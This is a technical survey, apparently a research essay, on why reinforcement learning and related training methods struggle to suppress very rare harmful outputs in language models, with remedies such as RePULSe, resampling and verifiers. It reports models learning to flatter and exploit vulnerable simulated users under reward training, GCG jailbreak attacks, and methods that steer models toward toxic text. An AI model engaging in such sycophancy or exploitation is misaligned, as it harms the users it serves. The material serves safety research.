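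Training also spreads its samples over many prompts. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with a 135-million-parameter model, the standard methods made four passes over 20,000 prompts and drew five outputs per prompt on each pass. This produced 400,000 outputs, but only 20 for each prompt. A violation with probability 0.001 on a single prompt has about a 2% chance of appearing in that prompt's 20 outputs.

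### A push that fades as it succeeds

Reinforcement learning gives each output a reward $R(y)$ and follows the policy gradient:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[(R(y)-b)\,\nabla \log p(y)\big] = \sum_y p(y)\,(R(y)-b)\,\nabla \log p(y).$$

The baseline $b$, usually the average reward, reduces noise without changing the expected gradient. In the last form, each output's contribution is weighted by its probability, so the push against a violation weakens as training makes it rarer.

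More samples would not fix this. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) study training with the exact gradient, to which every output contributes. In the simplest version of their model, each output has its own adjustable score, which changes at a rate of $p(y)$ times the difference between the output's reward and the average reward. The score of a violation with probability one in a million and reward −1 therefore falls by about a millionth of a point per unit of training time.

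Suppose a violation has probability $v$, training can change only its log-odds, and the reward is −1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is $-v$, and its derivative with respect to the log-odds is $-v(1-v)$. When $v$ is small, following this gradient lowers $v$ at a rate of about $v^2$. If the trainer instead lowers $\log v$, the derivative is $1-v$, which hardly changes as $v$ shrinks. The table gives the training time needed starting from $v = 0.01$. Assuming small steps, time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so ten steps at a learning rate of 0.1 take one unit.

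| Violation probability reached | Time when lowering $v$ | Time when lowering $\log v$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 900 | 2.3 |
| 0.0001 | 9,900 | 4.6 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 9.2 |

The exact semantic loss has the same weakness as the ordinary reward. It equals $-\log(1-v)$, and its derivative with respect to the log-odds is $v$.

Training on the one-edit neighbourhood of each sample reduces the noise in the push against a violation, but the average push still shrinks as the violation gets rarer. Suppose a violation of probability one in a million differs by one token from a harmless output of probability 0.01. A batch of 1,000 samples will contain the harmless output about ten times, and scoring its one-token edits will reveal the violation each time. But the model gives the violating token a conditional probability of only 0.0001 at that position. Multiplying this by 0.01 gives an average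 push of one in a million, the same as training only when the violation itself is sampled.

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) shows that the expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero whenever the standard deviation of its rewards is small. For a one-in-a-million violation with the rewards above, the standard deviation is 0.001. The optimiser Adam rescales the gradient of the whole batch rather than each prompt's gradient separately, so prompts with more varied rewards still dominate.

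Shang, Strauss and their co-authors also compare two training runs whose rewards differ only on a set of initially improbable outputs. For example, one run might penalise a rare violation while the other ignores it. If the rewards differ by 1 and the outputs' feature vectors have length at most 1, the theorem guarantees that the two models differ by at most 0.01 in total variation after one unit of time, provided the set's initial probability is below about one in a million. Each further unit of time lowers that threshold by a factor of 22,000, so the theorem covers only short training. The paper classes mistaken rewards on such outputs as benign because they barely affect average performance, but a developer who expects a billion uses cannot treat a missing penalty as benign.

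Many trainers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which draws several answers to a prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If all the rewards are equal, the update is zero. With eight answers per group and a violation probability of 0.001, more than 99% of groups contain no violations and so give no signal about them.

A group can also give a signal about common violations while missing a rare kind. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate this chance for rare correct answers, and the same arithmetic applies to violations. Let $\mu$ be the total violation probability and $\tau$ the probability of the rare kind. The chance that a group of $N$ contains both allowed outputs and violations, but none of the rare kind, is

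$$(1-\tau)^N - (\mu-\tau)^N - (1-\mu)^N.$$

For $\mu = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.001$, this is 18% with two answers per group, 56% with eight and 93% with 32. It falls only when groups are large enough to often include the rare kind, and is still 37% with 1,000 answers.

Such updates can even make the rare violation slightly more likely. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) analyses training that only penalises wrong answers, and finds that penalising a sampled token raises the scores of unsampled tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. If training removed all the common violations in the example and rescaled everything else, the probability of the rare kind would rise from 0.001 to 0.0011. The paper also notes that updates stop once the model consistently avoids its mistakes, and describes this as an advantage because it preserves existing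 knowledge. In safety training, however, this means updates can stop while rare violations remain.

### Training a second model to find violations

Zhao and colleagues designed their method, RePULSe, to keep supplying bad outputs after the model has almost stopped producing them. They train a second language model, the proposal $q$, alongside the main model $p$. The proposal learns to imitate the distribution

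$$\sigma(y) \propto p(y)\, e^{-\beta R(y)},$$

which favours low-reward outputs but still prefers those that the main model is relatively likely to write. A larger $\beta$ puts more weight on the worst outputs. Because $\sigma$ depends on $p$, it shifts as the main model learns.

The proposal starts as a copy of a language model, usually the main one, and trains to reduce $\mathrm{KL}(\sigma \,\|\, q)$. Putting $\sigma$ first penalises the proposal for leaving out kinds of bad output, whereas the reverse order would let it settle on a few. At each step, the trainer draws samples from $q$ and weights them by $\sigma(y)/q(y)$ to correct for its remaining errors. The main model then moves in the direction

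$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[(R(y)-b)\,\nabla \log p(y)\big] - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \sigma}\big[\nabla \log p(y)\big].$$

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, and the second directly lowers the probability of the bad outputs. Zhao and colleagues usually got the best results with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.2. Higher values hurt average performance too much, and lower values did too little to reduce bad outputs.

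The second term's gradient does not fade this way. If $\sigma$ contained exactly the model's violations in their current proportions, the expected gradient would be $\nabla \log p(V)$. The last column of the table uses this gradient, and each tenfold reduction there takes about the same time.

In principle, a trainer could get the same expected update by sampling from $p$ and giving each violation an extra penalty of $\alpha/v$. But with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $v$ at one in a million, the penalty would be 100,000, and a batch would almost never contain a violation to apply it to. The proposal makes the correction usable with ordinary batches.

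Zhao and colleagues first tested RePULSe on the two-token continuations of "This man is a", for which they could compute the violation probability exactly. The reward came from a toxicity classifier. Two standard methods, PPO and a version of the policy gradient called RLOO, lowered the violation probability quickly at first and then levelled off. RePULSe kept lowering it throughout training and reached a far lower probability than either method, with nearly the same average reward.

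By the end, the main model typically wrote neutral pairs such as "contributor contributor", while the proposal kept the first word and replaced the second with a crude one. These low-reward outputs are one edit away from the main model's samples, so a local penalty based on the same classifier would have covered them too. In longer outputs, the proposal can also change many tokens at once.

The usual KL penalty creates a trade-off between the return, meaning reward minus the penalty, and the probability of violations. The model with the highest return still gives violations some probability if the original model did, so making them any rarer must lower the return. With a strong KL penalty in the two-token experiment, RePULSe reached lower violation probabilities than standard training with extra penalties for low rewards, at similar returns.

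The larger tests used SmolLM-135M-Instruct with outputs of up to 20 tokens, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with up to 100. The prompts mixed harmful and ordinary requests. A reward model scored each output, and Zhao and colleagues counted scores below −5 for the smaller model and −7 for the larger one as bad. They chose these thresholds after reading outputs, so that most of the outputs counted as bad were egregious, although this meant missing milder ones.

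RePULSe received half as many updates of the main model as the standard methods because it needs samples from two models. It still improved the trade-off between return and bad outputs, though for the 135-million-parameter model the improvement appeared at the lower violation probabilities. RePULSe also did better than a version that drew its bad outputs from the main model instead of a proposal model.

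These tests could not measure violation rates near one in a million. Each trained small model generated 50,000 test outputs and each larger one 10,000, so even with no violations, the upper bounds on the violation rate would be 0.00006 and 0.0003. Repeating the training ten times for the small model and five times for the larger one makes the averages more precise, but a method could do well on these tests and still leave much rarer failures in place.

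Zhao and colleagues also attacked the models with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which searches for a string of tokens that, when added to a prompt, makes a harmful answer more likely. They used ten harmful prompts and counted an attack as successful if any of 1,000 answers was bad. RePULSe appeared to lower the success rate, but ten prompts provide limited evidence.

RePULSe's advantage over standard training depends on being close to convergence. With weaker KL penalties, when training still had far to go, two passes of RePULSe could beat two passes of standard methods but remained far behind four. Zhao and colleagues expect RePULSe to outperform these methods eventually with enough compute, but did not test this at the larger scales.

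The proposal also has to find bad outputs before it can supply them, and it may get little signal if the original model is very safe. A graded reward helps, since the proposal can move from mildly bad outputs towards worse ones. A target that included only outputs below a fixed threshold did worse, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that batches without such outputs gave the proposal nothing to learn from. A successful proposal is itself a harmful model, which someone could steal or misuse. Zhao and colleagues note that ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward reversed could produce a similar model.

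### Rare behaviour also escapes rewards

The factor $p(y)$ applies to rewards as well as penalties. If later training accidentally rewards a harmful behaviour, that reward does not directly reinforce the behaviour in a model that never produces it. Earlier safety training can therefore help protect the model from mistakes in later rewards.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, tested this with 11 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the models using GRPO, with a simulated user's predicted satisfaction as the reward. Half the users were easy to exploit because they wanted approval for a harmful choice or for their political views. The other half were more open to honest advice. The main measure was how much more harmful or sycophantic the model became towards the exploitable users than towards the others.

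In an environment where the model played a therapist, larger models exploited users less (rank correlation −0.84). To separate the effect of size from that of safety training, Eshuijs and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter base models, Llama-2 and Qwen1.5, which had not been through chat and safety training. Both became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size showed little or no exploitation. This suggests that the protection came from chat and safety training rather than from size alone.

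Elsewhere, the correlation with model size reversed. It was +0.81 when a general assistant gave advice on starting a harmful habit and +0.72 for political questions. Eshuijs and colleagues then changed the advice environment step by step. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation. After they also explicitly described vulnerable users and removed differences in writing style, the correlations approached those in the therapy environment. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit warnings, but also to be better at detecting from a user's tone that flattery will be rewarded.

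The buffer is better understood as delaying violations than as preventing them. In the one-parameter example, rewarding a violation by 1 instead of penalising it makes $v$ grow at a rate of about $v^2$. Starting from 0.001, $v$ takes 905 units of time to reach 0.01 and about 1,010 to reach one half. Qwen1.5-4B showed a similar pattern in the therapy environment. Its exploitation did not rise during the first half of training, then rose sharply and ended above that of the two smallest Qwen models. The example may not fully explain this pattern, since the network can also generalise from other behaviour.

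Models' outputs before training did not reliably predict which models would become harmful. This may be partly because Eshuijs and colleagues generated only 100 samples per model in each environment. A harmful strategy used in 1% of answers has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 samples. But each training run included about 1,500 answers to exploitable users, so the same strategy would appear about 15 times and could receive rewards.

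Eshuijs and colleagues argue that off-policy training bypasses the buffer because it can show the model harmful answers it would not write itself. The mechanism is plausible, but they trained only with GRPO, so their experiments do not compare on-policy and off-policy training.

### Coverage of the outputs that matter

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, provide a way to measure whether a model's samples reach a given set of outputs. Let $s$ be the distribution of the outputs that matter. Their *coverage profile* is

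$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(s \,\|\, p) = \Pr_{y \sim s}\left[\frac{s(y)}{p(y)} \ge N\right],$$

the share of those outputs that $p$ makes at least $N$ times less likely than $s$ does. A low value means good coverage. Chen and colleagues use it to study how well a model can find good answers by drawing many and keeping the best one. They prove that a good coverage profile is both necessary and sufficient for this to work with on the order of $N$ samples.

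A safety trainer needs the model to cover bad answers during training but wants the finished model to cover them as little as possible. Suppose the original model has violation probability 0.02, and the target divides every violation's probability by 1,000 and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. Let $s$ be the original model's distribution over violations. Each violation is about 49,000 times less likely under the target than under $s$. The profile is therefore 1 for every $N$ up to 49,000, so smaller batches cover none of the violations in this sense. A fixed collection of violations, such as the toxic texts in the GPT-2 experiment, does not lose coverage as the model improves, but it includes only the kinds someone has already collected.

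Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem of *missing mass* with a single rare outcome. If the outcome never appears in $n$ training examples, maximum likelihood gives it probability zero, and the KL divergence from the data to the model becomes infinite. Coverage stays good because, with probability at least $1-\delta$, an outcome missing from the data has a true probability of at most about $\ln(1/\delta)/n$. For $\delta = 0.05$, this is again $3/n$. Someone looking for good answers can usually ignore that much probability, but over a billion uses it may mean thousands of violations.

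### Estimating what ordinary sampling misses

An estimate of a very small violation probability can at least show whether more training is necessary. Angell and colleagues get one by adding a vector to the model's internal activations that weakens its refusals. They sample from this steered model and weight each harmful answer $y$ by $p(y)/q(y)$, where $p$ is the original model's probability of writing that answer and $q$ is the steered model's. Suppose the steered model gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, and the original model is 10,000 times less likely to write each such answer. In 500 steered samples, about 100 will be harmful, and each counts as 0.0001 of an answer. The estimate is then about $100 \times 0.0001/500$, or 0.00002.

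The method involves tuning the strength of the steering, how much of the original model to mix in, and the token at which to switch back to the original model entirely. With 1,000 steered samples per request, the results generally agreed with counts from 10,000 ordinary samples. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for the same accuracy.

Ordinary sampling cannot check the smallest estimates. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 was $5 \times 10^{-12}$, or about one harmful answer per 200 billion ordinary samples on average. The estimate for Qwen2.5-7B on the same request was exactly zero, although a softmax gives every output some probability. Importance sampling is correct on average, but a finite set of steered samples can miss a kind of harmful answer and make the estimate too low.

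*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) addresses this problem in a simpler setting. Parulekar and Liu estimate how often a random input makes a small transformer choose a particular token, for probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Methods that search for suitable inputs often find none and return zero. Parulekar and Liu instead divide the rare event into a series of more common ones. They start with many of the model's internal states, keep those closest to producing the token, make slightly altered copies of them, and repeat. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept, so six stages that each keep a tenth give one in a million.

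Their method often did better than the strongest alternative when the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. When the scoring penalized underestimates much more, the alternative could do better because it tended to overestimate, a bias that a safety developer might prefer. But the tests used models with one, two and four layers and single-token outputs, so the method is still far from estimating how often a chatbot gives dangerous instructions.

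A small violation probability for one prompt can also be misleading, because rewording the request can raise it sharply. Angell and colleagues asked another model to reword each request 25 times without trying to get past refusals. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most harmful rewording raised Phi-4's estimated violation probability from about one in a million to 0.19. For the gender question, Qwen2.5-7B's estimate rose from zero to 0.14.

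Jones and colleagues use a small test to forecast the highest violation probability of any prompt in a large deployment. They estimate each test prompt's violation probability and use the ten highest to fit a curve in which $-\log$ of the highest probability falls as a power of the number of prompts. Suppose the highest probability is $e^{-10}$ among 100 prompts and $e^{-7}$ among 1,000. The exponent shrinks by 30% with each tenfold increase in prompts, so the forecast is $e^{-4.9}$, or 0.007, among 10,000 prompts and 0.03 among 100,000.

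Forecasts of misuse that used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000 were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across a wider range of test sizes, forecasts were this accurate 72% of the time and underestimated the risk 34% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of a fixed harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little compute but can miss other ways of giving the same information.

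## Wider edits and resampling as remedies

A one-edit correction leaves all but one token of a sample unchanged, and the remaining tokens usually identify the mode. The most direct remedy is to keep fewer of the original tokens.

### Predicting several positions together

A *block* is a set of positions that the trainer hides together and the model predicts jointly from the rest. Pseudolikelihood uses blocks of one position, and a block that covers the whole output gives ordinary maximum likelihood. Li and colleagues prove that hiding $k+1$ random positions gives an estimate with variance no larger than hiding $k$, provided there are enough samples and the model class contains the true distribution. In their simulations with an Ising model, larger blocks gave smaller errors from the same amount of data.

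The chain rule gives a similar result for the local error. It splits the prediction of a block into two stages. The first predicts one of the block's tokens from the visible text, and the second predicts the others with that token also visible, which is the task for the smaller block. The first stage adds a KL divergence, which is never negative, so hiding another position never lowers the measured error.

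The gain can be small until the block is very large. In the earlier example with 20 binary tokens and a rare violating mode, the positions are interchangeable, so the error for a block of $k$ tokens is the sum of the last $k$ next-token divergences.

| Positions hidden together | Error measured | Share of the global error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.02% |
| 10 | 0.0026 | 4% |
| 13 | 0.0108 | 18% |
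| 18 | 0.0565 | 96% |
| 20 | 0.0591 | 100% |

Allowing more edits steeply increases the computation required. A 20-token output has about a million single-edit copies with GPT-2's vocabulary. With two edits, there are 190 pairs of positions and 2.5 billion ways to fill each pair, or about 480 billion copies. With three edits, there are about $10^{17}$. Limiting each position to 480 alternatives, as in the GPT-2 detoxification experiment, still leaves 44 million two-edit copies.

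A left-to-right model avoids this problem for blocks that run to the end of the output. The probability of such a block is a product of next-token probabilities, which the model already normalizes. To resample the block, the trainer keeps the first few tokens of the output and samples a new continuation, which can reach a different mode if the kept part is short enough.

Li and colleagues also allow the trainer to choose the block after looking at the text, for example to cover a whole phrase. The choice then carries information about the hidden words. If the trainer hides a pair of words only when one of them is on a banned list, anyone who knows this policy can infer that a hidden pair includes a banned word. The loss therefore has to weight each possible filling by the chance that the trainer would have hidden the same positions if the text had contained that filling.

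### Independent redraws get stuck

A masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens, can fill a whole block in one pass, but it draws each position separately. Li and colleagues prove that when a transformer decodes in parallel, the new tokens in each step must be independent of one another, given the old text. The surrogate in the pseudo-semantic loss has the same form.

Their example is an Ising model with a cluster of strongly coupled variables that slightly prefer $+1$. If most of the cluster starts at $-1$, resampling every variable at once given the others' old values sets nearly all of them to $-1$, and the same thing happens in the next round. For a cluster of 100 variables with very strong coupling, their bound implies that the majority stays at $-1$ for more than $10^{18}$ rounds with 99% probability. Resampling the whole cluster jointly does not depend on its old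 values, so if the positive mode is seven times as likely as the negative one, the cluster ends up in the positive mode about seven times out of eight.

This works only if the block contains the whole cluster. If the cluster occupies 10 of 20 positions, a random block of 15 contains all of it only 1.6% of the time.

Li and colleagues found a related problem in text. They adapted the language model T5 to translate by refining all positions in parallel. It scored about as well as left-to-right models on standard translation metrics, but on every dataset it wrote the same word twice in a row at least twice as often, not counting repeats also found in the reference translation. The repeated words attended to more similar parts of the source sentence than other neighbouring words did, though they did not attend more to each other. This similarity might help a trainer identify positions that belong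 in the same block. Translation is also a favourable case, since the source sentence rules out most outputs.

### Hiding everything some of the time

A *mask schedule* sets how often the trainer hides each set of positions. The mode-blindness theorem assumes that many tokens are always visible. Cai and Shi also prove a recovery bound for schedules that sometimes leave few. Suppose a share $\pi$ of training examples leaves at most $s$ tokens visible, and that so few tokens leave real doubt about the mode. If the masked loss exceeds its minimum by $\varepsilon$, the model's mode weight $w$ and the target's weight $\omega$ satisfy

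$$|w - \omega| \le K \sqrt{\varepsilon/\pi}.$$

The constant $K$ depends on $s$, on the range of possible weights and on how quickly the uncertainty falls as more tokens become visible. To halve the bound, a trainer must cut the excess loss to a quarter of its value or use such masks four times as often. The bound applies only when the two distributions are identical within each mode.

Hiding every token gives a much more general guarantee. The error on a fully hidden example is the KL divergence between the whole distributions. If a share $\pi_0$ of the examples hides everything, then

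$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, r) \le \varepsilon/\pi_0$$

for any model and target with a finite divergence. The schedule thus provides a tensorisation constant of at most $1/\pi_0$, however strongly the tokens depend on one another. With 10% full masks and an excess loss of 0.001, the global error is at most 0.01. For a target that breaks the rule once in a million outputs, the earlier bound then limits the model's violation probability to 0.0016.

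Cai and Shi prove that no finite constant works for every distribution if the schedule never hides all the tokens at once. The two-token example with $d = 0$ shows why, because the excess loss is zero whenever one token is visible, however wrong the mode weights are. Some targets have a finite constant without full masks, but the trainer would have to prove this for each target.

An edit always keeps part of a sample, so training on edits alone never includes a full mask. To guarantee a bound for every target, training must therefore also score newly sampled whole outputs. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty already does this. The identity given earlier for a single position also holds for whole outputs, so the KL penalty plus a penalty of $\ln 1000$ for each violation equals $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, r)$ plus an amount that training cannot change. If a trainer gave this objective a tenth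 of the total weight and the local error the rest, the constant in the bound would be at most 10. Like the earlier bounds, this one applies to expected values.

Common masking schedules differ greatly in how often they hide every token. A schedule that always hides 15% of the tokens never hides them all. Hiding each of 20 tokens with probability one half produces a full mask about once in a million examples, so the constant is about a million. If the trainer instead picks the number of hidden tokens uniformly from 0 to 20, the probability of a full mask is 1 in 21 and the constant is 21.

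These guarantees require the model to predict the hidden tokens jointly. Many masked models instead score each hidden token separately and add up the losses. When every token is hidden, the summed loss compares only the distributions at individual positions. In the two-token example, each token is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the probability $d$ that the tokens disagree. If the rule requires agreement, models with violation probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5 therefore get the same per-token loss under a full mask.

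Next-token training also scores one token at a time, but it scores the second token with the first visible, so it detects disagreement. A masked schedule can recover the whole divergence in the same way if its masks are suitably weighted and cover every stage from no visible tokens to all but one.

### Repairing a sample and reweighting it

Another approach is to keep the local surrogate, despite its errors, and correct its samples. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2024) do this during generation in *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, without changing the model's parameters. They aim to sample from the model's distribution restricted to the allowed outputs $A$.

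The standard way to enforce a rule during generation is to block any token that would make a violation unavoidable and rescale the probabilities of the others. This guarantees an allowed output but distorts the distribution. Suppose the rule forbids 11 in the two-token example with $d = 0.1$. The model still starts with 1 half the time and must then write 0, so it produces 10 half the time. Sampling from the original distribution restricted to allowed outputs would produce 10 only 9% of the time.

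Locally constrained resampling works on complete outputs instead.

1. Sample an output $\tilde y$ from the model.
2. Build the surrogate $q_{\tilde y}$ from the single-position conditionals around it, as in the pseudo-semantic loss.
3. Use a logical circuit to restrict the surrogate to allowed outputs, and draw a repaired output $y$ from it.
4. Give $y$ the weight
$$\frac{p(y)\, q_y(\tilde y)}{p(\tilde y)\, q_{\tilde y}(y \mid A)}.$$
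5. Repeat to get many candidates, and choose one with probability proportional to its weight.

The weight compares two ways of producing the same pair of texts. In the denominator, the model generates $\tilde y$ and the algorithm repairs it to $y$. In the numerator, the model generates $y$ and a draw from the surrogate around $y$ gives $\tilde y$. The numerator needs a second surrogate, so a 20-token candidate requires scoring about two million copies with GPT-2's vocabulary.

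| Output | Model restricted to the rule | Blocking tokens | Repair without weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 01 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Repair alone produces too many outputs with a single 1, mostly from samples of 11. A 01 repaired from 11 has a weight of only 0.021, compared with 0.99 for an unchanged sample of 00. As the number of candidates grows, resampling by these weights makes the proportions approach those in the first column, though they match exactly only in the limit. Every output obeys the rule however few candidates there are.

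The weights fail when no sample lands near a typical allowed output. The rule in the 20-token example forbids 11 or more ones. If the violating mode had 99.9% of the probability, a batch of 100 samples would contain nothing from the compliant mode about 90% of the time. In such a batch, the most likely repairs of a violating sample stop at ten ones, just inside the rule, and have weights of about 0.000007, whereas a sample from the compliant mode would have a weight near 1. But the algorithm rescales the weights to sum to 1, so it still returns a repair that obeys the rule but that the model would almost never write.

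The expected average of the unscaled weights is the model's probability of obeying the rule, which is 0.001 in this example. A batch with only repaired samples gives an estimate about 140 times too low. A low average could therefore serve as a warning, but it could mean either that compliance is rare or that the batch missed the compliant mode.

Ahmed, Belem and colleagues describe the same weakness in other sampling methods. Methods that draw complete outputs and then reweight them can need exponentially many samples when the constraint is improbable. Sequential Monte Carlo reweights partial outputs as they grow, but a few of them can end up with almost all the weight. A learned proposal, like the one Zhao and colleagues train to find bad outputs, can reduce the problem if it covers the right modes.

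### What resampling achieved

Ahmed and colleagues tested resampling on tasks similar to those for the pseudo-semantic loss. On the Warcraft maps, the share of valid paths rose from 76.6% to 100%, and the share of shortest paths from 62.0% to 78.1%. Resampling many outputs drawn from the unmodified model gave 84.5% valid paths and 69.1% shortest paths.

On Sudoku puzzles with ten missing entries, Llama3-8B with resampling solved every puzzle, while GPT-4o mini solved 44.9% and Gemini 1.5 Flash 26.2%. These results are weak evidence about the language models themselves, because only Llama3-8B used the circuit. With so few cells missing, the rules nearly always leave only one possible grid, which the circuit can find by itself.

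The detoxification test is more informative because a list of banned words still leaves many outputs possible. The table gives the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation.

| Method on Llama3-8B | All prompts | Toxic prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.26% | 38.30% | 14.45 |
| Blocking listed words | 12.47% | 32.43% | 14.50 |
| Resampling | 11.04% | 28.00% | 14.50 |

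Resampling removed nearly twice as much toxicity as blocking. Blocking an insult changes one word, whereas resampling can favour a different sentence. More than a quarter of the toxic prompts still led to a toxic continuation, because the guarantee covers only the listed words.

### Replacing the rule with a verifier

No logical circuit can express properties such as toxicity, so Ahmed, Belem and colleagues score complete texts with a neural network called a *verifier*. Their method, SConE, chooses the next token in five steps.

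1. Take the most probable next tokens as candidates.
2. For each candidate, draft a continuation with a small masked language model.
3. Build the local surrogate around the draft.
4. Run the verifier once on the draft $s$ to get its score $\phi(s)$, and compute how the score would change with small changes to the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens.
5. Estimate the average score over the surrogate, multiply the candidate's probability by this estimate, and rescale.

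The estimate in the last step is

$$\phi(s) + \nabla \phi(s) \cdot \big(\bar e - e(s)\big),$$

where $e(s)$ is the draft's average embedding and $\bar e$ is the average over the surrogate. Suppose the model gives two candidates probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the estimated chances of a harmless text are 0.2 and 0.9. The products are 0.12 and 0.36, so the second candidate's probability rises to 75%.

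Computing the exact next-token conditional of a safety target requires the probability that each prefix leads to a violation. SConE estimates a similar quantity, so it can change the mode weight at the first few tokens, before the text commits to a mode. But the estimate relies on a draft and a linear approximation around it, with no bound on the error. If the verifier's score comes from a logistic function, its slope is nearly zero when the score is close to 0 or 1, so a draft deep inside a violating mode gives almost no sign that harmless alternatives exist.

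In tests of SConE, Llama-3.2 (1B) generated ten continuations of up to 25 tokens for each of 400 prompts. With ordinary sampling, 37.25% of the prompts led to a toxic continuation. Best-of-N, which draws several outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, lowered this to 2.75%, and SConE to 0.25%, or one prompt. Perplexity rose from 12.2 with ordinary sampling to 15.5 with best-of-N and 14.9 with SConE.

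The reverse task, steering the model towards toxic text from harmless prompts, tests more directly how far each method can shift the model's outputs. Ahmed, Belem and colleagues found that SConE succeeded on 88% of these prompts and best-of-N on 37%. Best-of-N can only choose among outputs the model happened to sample, while SConE changes what the model samples. SConE's text was less natural, however, with an overall perplexity of 23.9 against 14.0 for best-of-N.

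In both tasks the same classifier steered the model and judged the results, so some of the improvement may come from exploiting the classifier's mistakes. A third test steered film reviews towards positive sentiment. The paper's table lists average scores of 93 for SConE and 61 for best-of-N, but its text reports much better results for best-of-N, so the size of SConE's advantage is uncertain.

### Smoothing until the modes overlap

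The remaining remedy changes the distribution on which the trainer compares the model and the target. *Fit Like You Sample* (Qin and Risteski, 2023) bases a training loss on *simulated tempering*, a method for sampling from distributions with separate modes. A tempered sampler alternates between moving its current point and changing the temperature. The modes merge at high temperatures, so the sampler can move from one to another before cooling down. The loss uses Gaussian noise in place of temperature and compares the model with the data at every noise level.

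They prove that this works for mixtures of normal distributions with the same covariance. The relevant Poincaré constant grows only polynomially with the dimension and with the diameter of the region containing the centres, and it does not depend on the number of modes or on the smallest mode weight. The bound is still very loose, since it involves the 22nd power of the diameter, so doubling the diameter multiplies it by about four million. Ordinary score matching, however, can become exponentially less efficient as the modes move further apart.

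The full result on sample size covers only estimating the centres when the mode weights are known, although Qin and Risteski expect it to extend easily to unknown weights. Luo and Hashemi prove a result with unknown weights for data that follow two opposite regression lines. If the trainer sums the score matching loss over all noise levels, up to one that removes nearly all the signal, the estimates have the same large-sample variance as maximum likelihood estimates.

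Dennehy and colleagues used images of handwritten digits, 40% of them ones and 60% eights, to test the effect of the noise levels. With a standard schedule of noise levels, the share of ones that a diffusion model generated had a relative error of 1%. With a schedule designed to pass quickly through the informative levels, the relative error was 31%, but the digits looked about as good. Samples that look good are therefore weak evidence that the mode weights are right.

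All of these guarantees are for continuous variables. Gaussian noise preserves the mode weights, but its apparent nearest equivalent for text, raising the temperature of the whole output distribution, does not. Raising the temperature means raising every output's probability to a power below 1 and rescaling. Suppose a model gives one fixed refusal 99% of the time and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over a million harmful answers. After taking square roots, the refusal has a weight of about 1 and the harmful answers have a total weight of 100, so harmful answers make up 99% of the heated distribution.

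Raising the temperature helps a Gibbs sampler leave a mode. *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (2026) considers a mode in which every single-token replacement that would leave the mode scores at least $\Delta$ below the token it replaces. At temperature $\tau$, the chance of leaving in one step is at most $|\mathcal V|\, e^{-\Delta/\tau}$, where $|\mathcal V|$ is the vocabulary size. For 30,000 tokens and $\Delta = 20$, this bound is about 0.00006 at temperature 1 and $10^{-13}$ at temperature 0.5. At temperature 2 the bound exceeds 1, so it no longer rules out easy escape, though this doesn't prove that escape is easy. The paper treats whether models such as BERT have modes like this as an empirical question.

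Raising the temperature of individual tokens may also fail to vary the choice that matters. *A Tale of Two Temperatures* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens in a flexible order. It defines fork tokens as those whose value nearly determines the meaning of the whole output, as the first word of a refusal often does. Under mild assumptions, raising the token temperature does not help preserve variety at these forks when the model fills in its most confident positions first. Left-to-right generation provably preserves more of that variety.

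Random masking is closer to Gaussian noise, because choosing the hidden positions independently of the text leaves the mode weights unchanged. To carry over the guarantees for score matching, a trainer would need to use masks that leave the mode uncertain often enough and compare the model and the target on partly hidden text. With a left-to-right model, that comparison is usually intractable, because the probability of a text with gaps is a sum over every way to fill them. The exception is again text with only its end hidden, because the model can compute the probability of the visible part in one pass.
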